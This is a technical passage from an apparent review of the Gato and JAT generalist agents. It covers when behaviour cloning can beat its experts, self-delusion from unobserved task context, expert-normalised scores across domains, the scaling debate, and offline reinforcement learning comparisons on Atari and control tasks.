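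Filtering episodes by score helps only to the extent that high-scoring episodes contain better decisions. If a game awards 10 or 2 points on a coin toss, keeping the 10-point episodes doesn't change the style of play the agent copies. Filtering whole episodes also discards good openings that led to poor finishes. If all the recordings are expert play, filtering only leaves less data to learn from. Gato's return filter has the same strengths and weaknesses.

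The other way to beat the teachers is to average out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyse a student that learns from several experts, any of whom may have supplied the action in a given situation. With unlimited data, the student's probabilities become the average of theirs. If it samples from those probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot beat the best of them. It can beat the best expert if it always takes the most probable action, or nearly always does so by sampling at a low "temperature", which shifts probability towards the most likely actions.

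Suppose three experts play a game with four possible moves in each position. Each expert knows the right move in a different third of the positions and guesses in the rest, so each is right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the time. A student trained to imitate all three learns the average of their move probabilities, which in every position is 1/2 for the right move and 1/6 for each wrong one. If the student samples from these probabilities, it is right half the time, but if it picks the most likely move, it is always right, because this in effect takes a vote among the experts. Picking the most likely move also removes the errors of a single expert that knows the best action but sometimes acts at random.

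The vote picks the wrong move when most of the experts make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on human chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when sampled at low temperature, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, while a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one by more than random blunders. Consistent with this, move choices were less varied in the 1500 data, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often, mostly openings and endgames.

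Their theory also treats each decision separately, but in a longer task the most likely action can be the wrong one. In the card game, a student trained on the winning games wins half the time if it always plays the most likely opening, a heart, and two thirds of the time if it samples.

Gato is not well placed to benefit from voting. Most of its tasks have only one expert, so the voters would be successive versions of the same agent, which are likely to share blind spots. Gato also samples its actions instead of always taking the most likely one. JAT, which outputs an average for continuous actions, could smooth away random jitter in an expert's movements. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising. It distinguishes denoising from skill selection, which is relying on the right expert for each input, and skill generalisation, which is combining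 what different experts know to handle something new. Denoising alone gives no reason to expect strategies that none of the experts had.

### When learning from the rewards should beat copying

Offline reinforcement learning can use information that filtering throws away. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* compares the two methods with the help of a number C, which measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. C is 1 if the recordings come from the best policy itself, and it rises if that policy often visits situations or takes actions that are rare in the data. For tasks with a maximum return of 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit on the loss from copying is

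(C − 1)T/2 + |S|T/N,

where |S| is the number of possible situations, N is the number of recorded steps and T is the effective length of the task. The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not contain N. With C at 1.01 and T at 100, it comes to 0.5, half the maximum return. The corresponding limit for a cautious offline learner, which assumes that poorly recorded actions are worth little, falls to zero as N grows.

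If C is exactly 1 and nothing else is known about the task, neither method has an advantage. Neither can learn from the recordings how to act in situations they do not cover. Offline reinforcement learning should do better if the starting positions differ between recording and use, or if only a few moments in the task require a precise action, as in the earlier doorway example.

Offline reinforcement learning can gain even more from imperfect recordings. If the data contain mistakes and detours but still cover the situations the best policy visits often, the upper bound on the offline learner's loss grows with the square root of the task length T. The bound for copying an equal amount of expert data grows with T itself, so making a task 100 times as long raises that bound by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for the offline learner. In a simulated task of picking up and placing an object,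 cloning expert recordings succeeded 14.5% of the time, while offline reinforcement learning on the same amount of noisier data succeeded 85.7% of the time.

Recordings of agents that are still learning, such as Gato's, include rewards and many mistakes, so they are close to the kind of data that favours offline reinforcement learning. But in the same experiments, offline reinforcement learning without careful tuning did about as well as cloning on expert data, or worse.

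### How a student can mistake its own actions for evidence

A student that doesn't know which task it faces can go wrong even with unlimited data and a network of any size. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Scott Reed, the first author of the Gato paper, was a co-author.

Suppose a robot arm faces a half-open window. In one task it should open the window by pushing left, and in the other it should close it by pushing right. The expert knows the task and pushes the correct way 90% of the time. After each push, a light turns green or red. It is green 75% of the time after a correct push and 25% of the time after a wrong one. The student sees the pushes and the lights but isn't told the task.

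In the expert's recordings, a push to the left raises the odds of "open" over "close" by a factor of nine, and a red light after that push lowers them by a factor of three. A network that learns to predict the expert well will use both clues, which is correct on the recordings.

Now suppose the student acts and the task is "close". It starts with no information about the task and happens to push left. This push is not evidence about the task, but the network treats it like any other push in the sequence and raises the odds of "open" by a factor of nine. The red light then lowers them by only a factor of three, so after one failure the probability of "open" has risen from 50% to 75%. The table continues the example for a student that keeps pushing left and getting a red light.

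| Failed pushes to the left | Probability of "open" if own pushes count as evidence | Next push is left | Correct probability of "open" | Next push should be left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 4% | 13% |

Each failure makes the student more likely to repeat it. In symbols, the network's implicit estimate is

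P(task | action, observation) ∝ P(task) · P(action | task) · P(observation | task, action).

When the student itself chose the action, the middle factor should be left out. Ortega and colleagues write the corrected version with do(action) in place of action, a notation from causal inference for something set from outside. They simulated a similar game with five buttons, in which the expert pressed the best one 60% of the time. In one run, the uncorrected student pressed the same wrong button 19 times out of 20.

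A more reliable expert can make this worse. If the expert in the window example had been right only 70% of the time, a push would multiply the odds by 2.3, and the red light would outweigh it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found such a threshold in their five-button experiments, where a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could turn a student that eventually matched the expert into one that was still repeating its first guess after 2,000 steps. Students trained on their own runs matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. In several continuous control tasks, access to past steps made behaviour-cloned students worse.

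This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues. Their guarantee requires a student that can represent the expert's policy, and a student can't do that if the policy depends on something the student cannot observe. The same reasoning suggests a limit to JAT's use of rewards to identify the task. A reward can correct a bad start, but a network trained on very reliable experts may give too much weight to the actions it has already taken.

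A demonstration prompt helps because its actions came from an expert. Three demonstrated pushes to the right put the odds of "close" at 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. If the student then happens to push left and gets a red light, the faulty update lowers the odds only to 243 to 1, and the next push will almost certainly follow the correct task's policy. Reed and colleagues give this as a reason for prompting Gato with a successful demonstration. The problem hardly arises in most Atari games, since the screen identifies the game.

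The prompt does not reveal other hidden facts, such as where the key is, which only the BabyAI bot knew. If the student goes left by chance, it can then treat its own choice as evidence that the key is on the left. New observations also gradually push the demonstration out of Gato's short context window. Reed and colleagues report that different kinds of prompt gave very similar results in early tests, and they attribute this to the short context. Those tests therefore give little indication of how much self-delusion the prompts prevented.

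A fuller remedy is to let the student act during training while an expert who knows the task supplies the correct action at each step. The student then learns that its own past actions are not evidence about the task. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, and Reed and colleagues left it for future work. In practice it resembles DAgger, but the expert's help is needed even if the student has unlimited data. Recordings alone cannot in general replace that help, because once the student departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining on the student's own actions can also remove the delusion without an expert to correct them, but the student must still interact with the environment.

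## Scores against the experts on the training tasks

Gato scored more than halfway from random play to expert level on over 450 of a stated 604 tasks. Reed and colleagues ran it 50 times on each simulated training task and averaged the results. DeepMind's list of training data divides the 604 into 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images, which have no expert scores to compare with. The count of 450 also excludes the real robot arm, which leaves 595 simulated tasks, the same number given in *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a short summary of the work. Gato therefore passed the halfway mark on about 76% of the tasks that could count.

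### Gato's scores by domain

The mix of tasks matters more than the exact total. These are Gato's average expert-normalised scores in the twelve domains for which Reed and colleagues give one:

| Domain | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0% |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% |
| Control Suite, from joint readings | 30 | 63.6% |
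| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, extended set with random game settings | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

Gato scores about 76% averaged over the tasks in this table and about 65% averaged over the twelve domains. The difference comes mostly from DeepMind Lab, which has many near-identical levels. Without it, the average per task falls to 62%.

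The count of 450 has the same bias. If no DeepMind Lab score exceeded 100%, Gato must have passed the 50% mark on at least 210 of the 254 levels to average 91.4%. It also passed on all the BabyAI levels and 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks. These three domains then account for at least 300 of the 450 passes, so Gato passed on at most roughly 60% of the remaining 250 tasks.

On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level, Gato scored 75%. Two published agents trained only on this level, with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%. Gato trained on about 100,000 demonstrations of the level, along with data from hundreds of other tasks.

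Gato's low score on the Control Suite from images is harder to explain. Having to work out joint angles and speeds from images, often with only a few timesteps in its context window, may be part of the reason. But Gato did well on DeepMind Lab, which also uses images. The two Control Suite datasets also came from different kinds of expert, so the gap between 63.6% and 26.3% may not be due to images alone.

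On the standard Atari games, Gato averaged only 30.9% of expert level, but it matched or beat the average human on 23 of them and scored more than twice the human average on 11. Many of the experts were far better than people, so Gato could beat the average human at a game while reaching only a small fraction of its expert's score.

### The same design on one domain at a time

DeepMind also trained two models with Gato's design, each on a single domain. The first learned all 50 Meta-World tasks with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Gato. Its success rate was 96.6%, averaged over 500 runs per task. The second was the same size as Gato and learned the 51 standard Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The experts had also scored below the average human on the other seven games.

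The Atari result narrows down why Gato fell short. Behaviour cloning on expert recordings was enough to reach human level in every game where the recordings showed play at that level. On 21 games, therefore, something about training the generalist held it back. There are at least three candidates:

- **Capacity.** Gato had to fit Atari and everything else into the same number of parameters.
- **Training time.** Standard Atari games filled 9.5% of Gato's batches and all of the specialist's. With equally long training, the specialist would have processed about ten times as much Atari. Reed and colleagues don't give its training length.
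- **Interference.** A change to the weights that improves one task can damage another, even in a network with room to spare.

The comparison cannot separate these explanations. To do that, DeepMind would have needed to train a larger generalist on the same mixture, or one of the same size for longer. Reed and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that a bigger Gato would do better, though they also mention offline reinforcement learning as a possible remedy. They compare the Atari specialist with human scores but give no expert-normalised average, so it may have matched its experts or only exceeded a much lower human score.

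A small network can learn all fifty Meta-World tasks, which share one arm and one set of motors, so capacity need not be a problem when tasks resemble one another. The gap between Gato's 87.0% and the specialist's 96.6% does not measure how much performance a generalist loses, because the first figure is based on reward and the second on successes. An arm that finishes every task slowly could have perfect success and a mediocre return. Gato also received the exact state of the physics simulator, while the specialist received only the benchmark's standard readings.

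*Scaling False Peaks*, an O'Reilly essay on Gato, describes its notable achievement as using a single model for all tasks, so that learning to ace Space Invaders does not interfere with the ability to chat. Gato did keep many skills in one set of weights, which was not guaranteed. But Space Invaders is not among the 23 games on which it reached the human average, and the Atari specialist's results suggest that sharing the network across tasks hurt Gato's performance.

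### JAT's scores

JAT, the smaller open counterpart of Gato, reached an interquartile mean of 65.8% of expert level over all its control tasks. Gallouédec and colleagues tested the final network for 100 episodes on each task. They also worked out plain averages for a comparison with Gato:

| Domain | JAT, interquartile mean | JAT, plain average | Gato, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 99.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
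| MuJoCo bodies | 84.8% | 73.6% | not trained on these |
| Meta-World | 65.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% |
| Atari | 14.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% |

The two averages disagree because they treat unusual tasks differently. On BabyAI, JAT matched the scripted bot on many levels but did badly on a few. It scored 53% on the Boss Level, 48% on a version of it without locked doors, and 2% on a level that requires moving two objects across a room. The interquartile mean excludes these failures, so it makes JAT look almost perfect. On Atari, JAT came close to its expert on a handful of games, such as Krull (93%) and Boxing (92%), but barely beat random play on many others. There, the interquartile mean excludes the good results and makes JAT look worse.

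Gallouédec and colleagues present JAT's 31.1% on Atari as slightly better than Gato's 30.9%, but advise "great caution" in comparing them because the experts differ. Even the ranking is doubtful, because the individual scores in their table of games average about 25% over the 55 games where the expert beat random play, which would put JAT behind Gato. The BabyAI comparison covers 39 levels for JAT and 46 for Gato. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the seven missing levels are easy ones, which would favour Gato, but they couldn't identify them.

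JAT's results on simulated bodies varied widely. It matched the expert on a swimming body and reached 88% of expert level on a four-legged one, but only 10% on a walking humanoid. On Meta-World it reached expert level on a fair number of tasks but learned nothing on a few, such as basketball. DeepMind's Meta-World specialist, less than half JAT's size, succeeded at basketball 96.4% of the time, so the task does not need a large network. DeepMind prompted its agents with a demonstration by default, which fits the suspicion that JAT failed because it could not identify the task. But the two systems also had different experts, data and ways of choosing actions, any of which could explain the result.

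### Why copying worked in Pong and failed in Breakout

Pong and Breakout look like similar problems. In both, the player moves a paddle to meet a ball. JAT's scores could hardly be further apart:

| Game | Random play | Expert | JAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 21.0 | 13.7 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 703.0 | 8.8 |

For Pong, the expert-normalised score is

(13.7 − (−20.7)) / (21.0 − (−20.7)) = 34.4 / 41.7 = 82%.

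For Breakout, it is

(8.8 − 1.7) / (703.0 − 1.7) = 7.1 / 701.3 = 1%.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring rules. In Pong, a missed ball gives the opponent one point, and play restarts with a new serve. A Breakout player has five balls and keeps scoring while each stays in play, so the score depends on long unbroken runs. A player that returns each ball with probability p makes an average of p/(1 − p) returns before a miss, which is 9 if p is 0.9 and 99 if p is 0.99. A student that misses one ball in ten would therefore score a small fraction of what a student that misses one in a hundred scores, although both press the right button nearly all the time.

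This can't be the whole explanation, because JAT was far from a 90% return rate. The lowest bricks in Breakout are worth a point each, so a score of 8.8 from five balls means fewer than two bricks per ball. That corresponds to a return rate p of about 0.64, with JAT missing roughly one return in three. JAT must also have lost some games of Pong, because its scores there had a standard deviation of 13.3, which is too large for a player that never loses when the best possible score is 21.

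The expert recordings probably suited Pong better than Breakout. Pong returns to much the same position after every point, so even a short recording contains many examples of each situation. In Breakout, the screen changes with every brick broken. A full wall is worth 432 points, so an expert that averages 703 has usually cleared the first wall and is well into the second. Much of its recorded play therefore involves half-empty walls that a student scoring nine points never sees. Gallouédec and colleagues collected about 500,000 interactions per game, so the longer each playthrough lasts, the fewer openings the recordings include.

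An agent trained by imitation can match an expert's score on Breakout. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned a separate expert for each of eight Atari games, including Breakout. Their students were convolutional networks with at most 5 million parameters, and each learned from about a billion recorded samples, roughly 2,000 times as many as JAT had per game. The best students reached the expert's return on every game except Space Invaders.

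These students had more data than JAT and only one game to learn, so we can't tell which advantage explains their success. The eight-game student of Parisotto and colleagues beat its expert at Breakout with the help of expert corrections, so sharing a network among games doesn't by itself prevent expert-level play. JAT had so few recordings, and no corrections, that it had little chance to learn what to do when its paddle was slightly out of place.

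Another possible cause is causal confusion, in which a student relies on a clue that predicts the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Experts often hold a button for several frames, so repeating the last button can be a good prediction. A student that learns this rule can score well on recorded data but react too late in play. Tuyls and colleagues list causal confusion among the known problems of imitation, and JAT receives its own past actions as input. Nobody has tested whether causal confusion explains the Breakout score, and it should also affect Pong.

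### What 50% or 100% of an expert means

How close Gato appears to come to expert performance on Meta-World depends heavily on the threshold used. It passed 50% of expert score on 44 of the 45 tasks, 80% on 35, and 90% on only 3, so the first figure alone would suggest success and the last alone would suggest failure. The threshold matters less on the Control Suite tasks with joint readings as input. Gato passed 50% on 21 of those 30 tasks and 80% on 18, so it seems to have learned most of them well and failed to learn most of the others.

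Similar averages can also come from very different behaviour. In JAT's Meta-World results, the student's average return was 47% of the way to the expert's on picking an object from a bin and 51% on pressing a button from above. On the bin task, returns averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 222, as one would expect if the arm often succeeded completely and often failed completely. On the button task, they averaged 266 with a standard deviation of 77, while the expert averaged 490, so the arm more often did something in between. On a third task, sliding a plate backwards, the student averaged 197 against the expert's 718, with a standard deviation of only 1.7, so it apparently made the same mistake every time. A 50% threshold passes only the button task, and it does not distinguish the inconsistent performance on the bin task from the consistent failure on the plate task.

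A weak expert can produce an equally misleading score. In Pitfall, a random player loses 229 points, JAT's expert loses 1.4 and JAT loses 6.7. JAT therefore scores 98%, although neither it nor its expert made any progress towards the game's aim of collecting treasure. In Asterix, JAT's 800 points give it 17% against its own weak expert, but would give it only 0.06% against R2D2.

The scale stops being useful when the expert is barely better than random play. In Solaris, random play earns 1,236 points and the expert 1,354, so only 118 points separate 0% from 100%. JAT scores 43% there, with a standard deviation of 381 percentage points. In Bowling, random play beats the expert, so a higher game score gives a lower percentage, and Gallouédec and colleagues rightly leave that score out.

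Researchers must also decide which of an expert's scores counts as 100%. Gallouédec and colleagues used the average of the recorded episodes. Reed and colleagues describe Gato's scale as based on the expert's maximum score. If an expert's best sustained stretch averages 400 points but the recordings average 360, a perfect copy of the recordings would score about 100% on the first scale and 90% on the second. This choice may account for part of Gato's shortfall, but not enough to explain a score of 30.9%.

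### How scores changed with size and data

Reed and colleagues trained three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and tracked their scores during training. They averaged each version's expert-normalised scores within each domain and then across domains, which keeps DeepMind Lab from dominating the overall score. The larger networks consistently scored higher after the same number of training tokens.

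This supports the view that capacity limited Gato's performance, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law or predict where the improvement would stop. Larger networks also use more computation per token, so a comparison at an equal number of tokens favours them. The experiment didn't vary the amount of data.

Tuyls and colleagues varied both. For a fixed amount of computation, a very small network cannot represent the expert, and a very large one gets through too few samples, so the best size lies in between. They trained networks of many sizes at many budgets and looked at how this best size changed. Besides Atari they used NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that creates a new dungeon for every playthrough. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. With a computation budget C, they found that the lowest prediction loss on NetHack required

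network size ∝ C^0.61 and number of samples ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the computation, the network should be about 4 times as large and train on about 2.5 times as many samples. Choosing the best network by its game score instead gave nearly equal exponents for size and data under one of the two methods, so both should grow about threefold. Growing only the network, as in Gato's curve, would eventually waste computation.

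Tuyls and colleagues also found that a lower prediction loss went with a higher score in every game. Gato's loss, by contrast, was a poor guide to its return, but Reed and colleagues were looking at held-out tasks, whereas Tuyls and colleagues tested each student on the game it had learned.

In Atari, scores rose with computation until they levelled off at the expert's average. In NetHack, the best student had about 55 billion samples to learn from and scored 7,784 with one type of character, well ahead of the previous best of 4,504 for a student trained only on recordings. But the expert averaged 17,274 in the recordings, and the fitted curve levels off well below that.

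The student's limited view of the game is a likely reason for the gap. AutoAscend tracks what it has seen throughout a long game, and the student predicted AutoAscend's actions considerably better as Tuyls and colleagues lengthened its context to 4,096 steps. Prediction also improved when they let the student see the inventory, which AutoAscend consults and earlier students often lacked. These tests measured prediction loss, so they don't show how much of the gap in score would close. Even a perfect copy of AutoAscend would play poorly compared with human players, who average around 127,000 points.

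### The dispute over scale

Gato set off a public argument about whether making systems like it larger would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable and wide-ranging as human intelligence. On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project at DeepMind, replied to an opinion piece in a technology publication by writing on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The game was the pursuit of AGI. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* includes the full thread.

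His claim was broader than the slogan. The remaining work he listed included making models bigger, but also safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He called for research on memory in particular and dismissed philosophy about symbols as unnecessary. Press coverage left some of this out. The Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* reported him as saying that Gato just needed to be scaled up to rival human intelligence.

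The opinion piece had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play 600 ways. The Next Web's writer saw nothing in the paper that pointed towards general intelligence, which would have to learn new tasks without prior training. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the same month that systems like Gato still mixed brilliance with baffling errors, and that billions of dollars of scaling had not fixed problems critics had described since 1988. He wanted researchers to borrow more from the study of human thought, but conceded that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas, saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation.

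Gato's scaling curve supports the claim that a larger Gato would have copied its experts better. It cannot show whether a larger model would also generalize better to new tasks, because it measured tasks from the training set. Scores on those tasks would be expected to rise even if larger models only stored the expert policies more faithfully.

Later work supports this narrower claim and extends it to the amount of training data. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes agents that use language models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to operate specialised software. For every amount of training data, the larger models succeeded more often, although they had not been consistently better before this training. At the largest amounts of data, the smallest model had largely stopped improving, while the other two continued to improve. A small network can thus lack the capacity to benefit from more examples,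 which may also have happened to Gato on Atari.

More training data also helped outside computer use. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a robot policy of fixed design improved as its training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance's researchers trained a game-playing agent on more than 500 billion tokens and found that adding data from other games and other kinds of input continued to help. In *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues trained a model to imitate players' actions in 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games. This improved success on unfamiliar games by up to 52% relative to training from scratch.

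These systems have moved away from Gato's recipe to some extent. NitroGen learned from public gameplay videos instead of trained experts, and OS-Wizard's agents started from existing language models. Such changes fit the "innovative data" on de Freitas's list, and his position is hard to refute because almost any improvement counts as solving a scaling challenge. The slogan on its own is harder to defend, because the NetHack students improved steadily with size and data but were still on course to level off below their expert. This was probably because they lacked information and memory that the expert used.

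More than three and a half years after his first reply, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the opposing view, that enlarging language models would be enough for AGI, was finished. If his claim is read more broadly to mean that larger models and more data no longer help, it doesn't fit the results from 2026, in which agents continued to improve with both.

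## Copying compared with reward-based training on the same tasks

Gato's experts, data and network size all affected its low Atari scores, so the scores are not enough to determine whether reward-based training would have done better. A fairer test keeps the tasks or the recordings the same and changes how the network learns from them. In most such tests, copying has done about as well as reward-based learning when the recordings showed good play, and worse when they showed poor play. The main exception is tests in which agents learn many levels of a game and then play new ones.

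### Requesting a high return on 41 Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google, 2022), which appeared at about the same time as Gato, describes a single transformer that plays 41 Atari games. The transformer learned from recordings of DQN agents at every stage of their training, from beginner to expert. For each game, two DQN training runs supplied 100 million steps, for a total of 4.1 billion.

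Each timestep becomes 36 image patches, followed by the return still to come, the action and the reward. The original Decision Transformer placed the return before the observation, so a user had to supply it. Placing the return after the image lets the network predict it, in effect estimating how many more points the recorded player went on to score. The program reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so a point here means one scoring event, regardless of its value in the game.

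If the network acted on its raw predictions, it would play like a typical player in the recordings. The program therefore shifts the predicted returns upwards before each action. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(expert | R, history) · P(R | history),

where R is the return still to come. Lee and colleagues assume that the first factor on the right grows exponentially with R. Taking logarithms then gives, up to a constant,

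log P(R | expert, history) = log P(R | history) + κ(R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low).

Returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, and κ, which sets the strength of the shift, is 10.

Suppose the network gives a return of 20 a probability of 99% and a return of 80 a probability of 1%. The added term is 3.3 for 20 and 8.3 for 80, a difference of 5, so the formula multiplies the odds of 80 by e⁵, or about 148. The program therefore requests 80 about 60% of the time. If the network had given 80 a probability of 0.01%, the program would request it about 1.5% of the time. The requested returns are therefore usually high but plausible. The network then predicts an action based on the requested return, and the process repeats at the next frame.

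The largest model, with 200 million parameters, reached an interquartile mean of 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recordings. Lee and colleagues also trained a transformer of the same size to clone the same recordings without the return tokens, and it did worse. They report that the return-conditioned model scored higher on 31 of the 41 games, but in their table of raw scores it is ahead on 35, a few by tiny margins. The return-conditioned model scored 14,706 on Asterix, against 5,163 for the cloned model, and 291 on Breakout, against 186.

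Both models use the same data and basic network, so this comparison isolates the effect of the return information. But the test is hard on cloning because the cloned model also had to imitate beginner-level play. Gato's training data excluded low-scoring episodes, which avoided this problem.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave cloning the same advantage by training 40-million-parameter versions of both models on only the top tenth of each game's episodes, ranked by return. Filtering improved cloning, but not enough to match return conditioning on the full data. Return conditioning did worse on the filtered data than on the full set, so the weaker play must have helped. It may have shown the network which actions lead to poor results, or just provided many more screens to learn from. Scarce data was therefore probably not the only reason Chen and colleagues got a similar result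 on Atari.

The recordings' 101% average includes beginners' games, so the network's 126% average does not mean that it outplayed its experts. Specialist agents trained on a single game still scored higher than the generalist. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once, so its exact score is somewhat uncertain. Five training runs of the 40-million-parameter version averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest model's 25-point lead over the recordings is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the smaller model had no such lead.

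### How much depends on the requested return

The formula is the same for every game, although a return of 80 may be routine in one game and impossible in another. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that the formula can set target returns that never occur in a game's recordings. The network then has to predict an action in a situation its training did not cover.

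They replaced the exponential assumption with a count from the recordings. For each return, they calculated what share of the episodes with that return came from the last tenth of the DQN agent's training, which they treated as expert play. If 200 episodes ended with a return of 30 and 150 of them came from that last tenth, the share is 75%. They also compared the network's predicted returns with the returns in the recordings, and relied more on the recordings when the two disagreed.

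Without any retraining, these changes raised the interquartile mean from 135% to 173% of human level on the 39 games with available human scores. Scores rose by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. Breakout rose from 849% to 1,131% of human level, while Frostbite fell from 50% to 19%. Most of the overall gain came from the count from the recordings, which alone raised the interquartile mean to 161%, compared with 137% for the other change alone.

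Both procedures used the same weights, so the original one had failed to draw out much of what the network had learned. This complicates any comparison between return conditioning and another method, because a low score may result from how the network was conditioned rather than from what it learned. The improved procedure also requires knowing which recordings came from late in training, and a collection of recordings from unknown players would lack that information.

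### Why Q-learning seemed not to scale

Return conditioning uses rewards only to label the recordings. Q-learning uses rewards to estimate the value of each action, which should let it combine the good parts of different episodes. When Lee and colleagues trained an offline version of Q-learning on the same games, larger networks did no better than small ones. They attributed this to Q-learning basing its estimates on other estimates, which they considered unstable in large networks.

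The offline setting does create a problem for Q-learning. The update r + γ max Q(s′,a′) uses the highest value among all the actions available in the next situation. If the network happens to overrate an action that nobody took in the recordings, the update picks that action, and no experience ever corrects the error. CQL, the method in these experiments, counters this by adding the following penalty to the loss:

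log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a),

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all actions a′. The penalty pushes down the values of actions in general and pushes up the value of the recorded one. It is also exactly the behaviour-cloning loss for a network that turns its Q-values into action probabilities in the usual way, so CQL is partly a form of copying.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, traced the failure to the choice of network. Like Lee and colleagues, who had used the convolutional network from the IMPALA agent, they saw scores fall as that network grew. Scores rose with size when they used ResNets, a family of networks common in image recognition. The return-conditioned agent that Lee and colleagues had built on the IMPALA network also got worse as it grew, which is further evidence that Q-learning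 itself was not the cause.

Kumar and colleagues made two other changes that raised scores substantially. Having the network predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single value raised the median score of a large ResNet from 59.5% to 98.9% of human level. They suspect that using squared error to predict a single value lets games with large values dominate training. Fixing the overall size of the network's internal feature vectors raised the same network's median score on six games from 80.4% to 98.0%.

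They compared the resulting method, Scaled Q-learning, with a multi-game Decision Transformer on 40 games. One dataset covered the DQN agents' whole training, and the other only the first fifth of it. All the scores are interquartile means as a percentage of human level:

| Recordings | Average in the recordings | Scaled Q-learning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training run | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |
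| First fifth of training | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |

The 2.3-point difference in the first row means little, since the main experiments used one training run each. The gap in the second row is too large to dismiss for that reason. It fits the expectation that Q-learning is better than return conditioning at stitching episodes together. But the Decision Transformer also fell well below the average of the recordings it was trained on, which poor stitching alone would not explain. Early recordings contain fewer high returns, so the model may have been conditioned on returns absent from its training data, a problem Tatematsu and Wachi later found on the full data.

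The comparison doesn't completely isolate the learning method. The Decision Transformer had a different type of network with more than twice as many parameters, and it was trained on randomly altered images. The second dataset is also a fifth the size of the first, so the amount of data changed along with its quality. The Decision Transformer's 111.8% is lower than the 126% in the original paper, perhaps because Kumar and colleagues used half as many steps per game.

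### Actor-critic training at Gato's size

DeepMind later ran a comparison much closer to Gato. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) trained the Perceiver-Actor-Critic (PAC), a network of about a billion parameters, on 132 simulated and real control tasks. Their data included Gato's recordings for 32 Control Suite tasks and robot-arm recordings from RoboCat and another project.

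An actor-critic agent has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their values, Q(s,a). For each situation, PAC calculates an improved policy from a slightly older copy of the actor:

π_improved(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η).

The setting η controls how strongly the critic's values affect the improved policy. Suppose the old actor picks left and right equally often, and the critic rates right higher than left by η. The formula multiplies the odds of right by e, so the improved policy picks right 73% of the time.

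The actor then learns from the recordings and the improved policy together:

The training loss is L = α · (loss for copying the recordings) + (1 − α) · (loss for copying the improved policy) + β · (loss for the critic), where α sets the balance between the two copying losses and β sets the weight of the critic's loss.

The actor is trained purely by behaviour cloning when α is 1 and follows only the critic when α is 0, in which case it may drift towards actions that are absent from the recordings and that the critic overrates. The standard version of PAC sets α to 0.75. If the recorded actions are split equally between left and right, this pulls the actor towards going right 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 73%, or about 56% of the time.

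Changing α and β changes the learning method without changing the network. On the Control Suite tasks, this gave the following averages, as a percentage of expert return:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Gato | 63.6% |
| New network, cloning successful episodes only | 75.8% |
| New network, cloning all episodes, with a critic that doesn't influence the actor | 84.6% |
| PAC | 87.7% |
| PAC with α tuned for each dataset | 92.1% |

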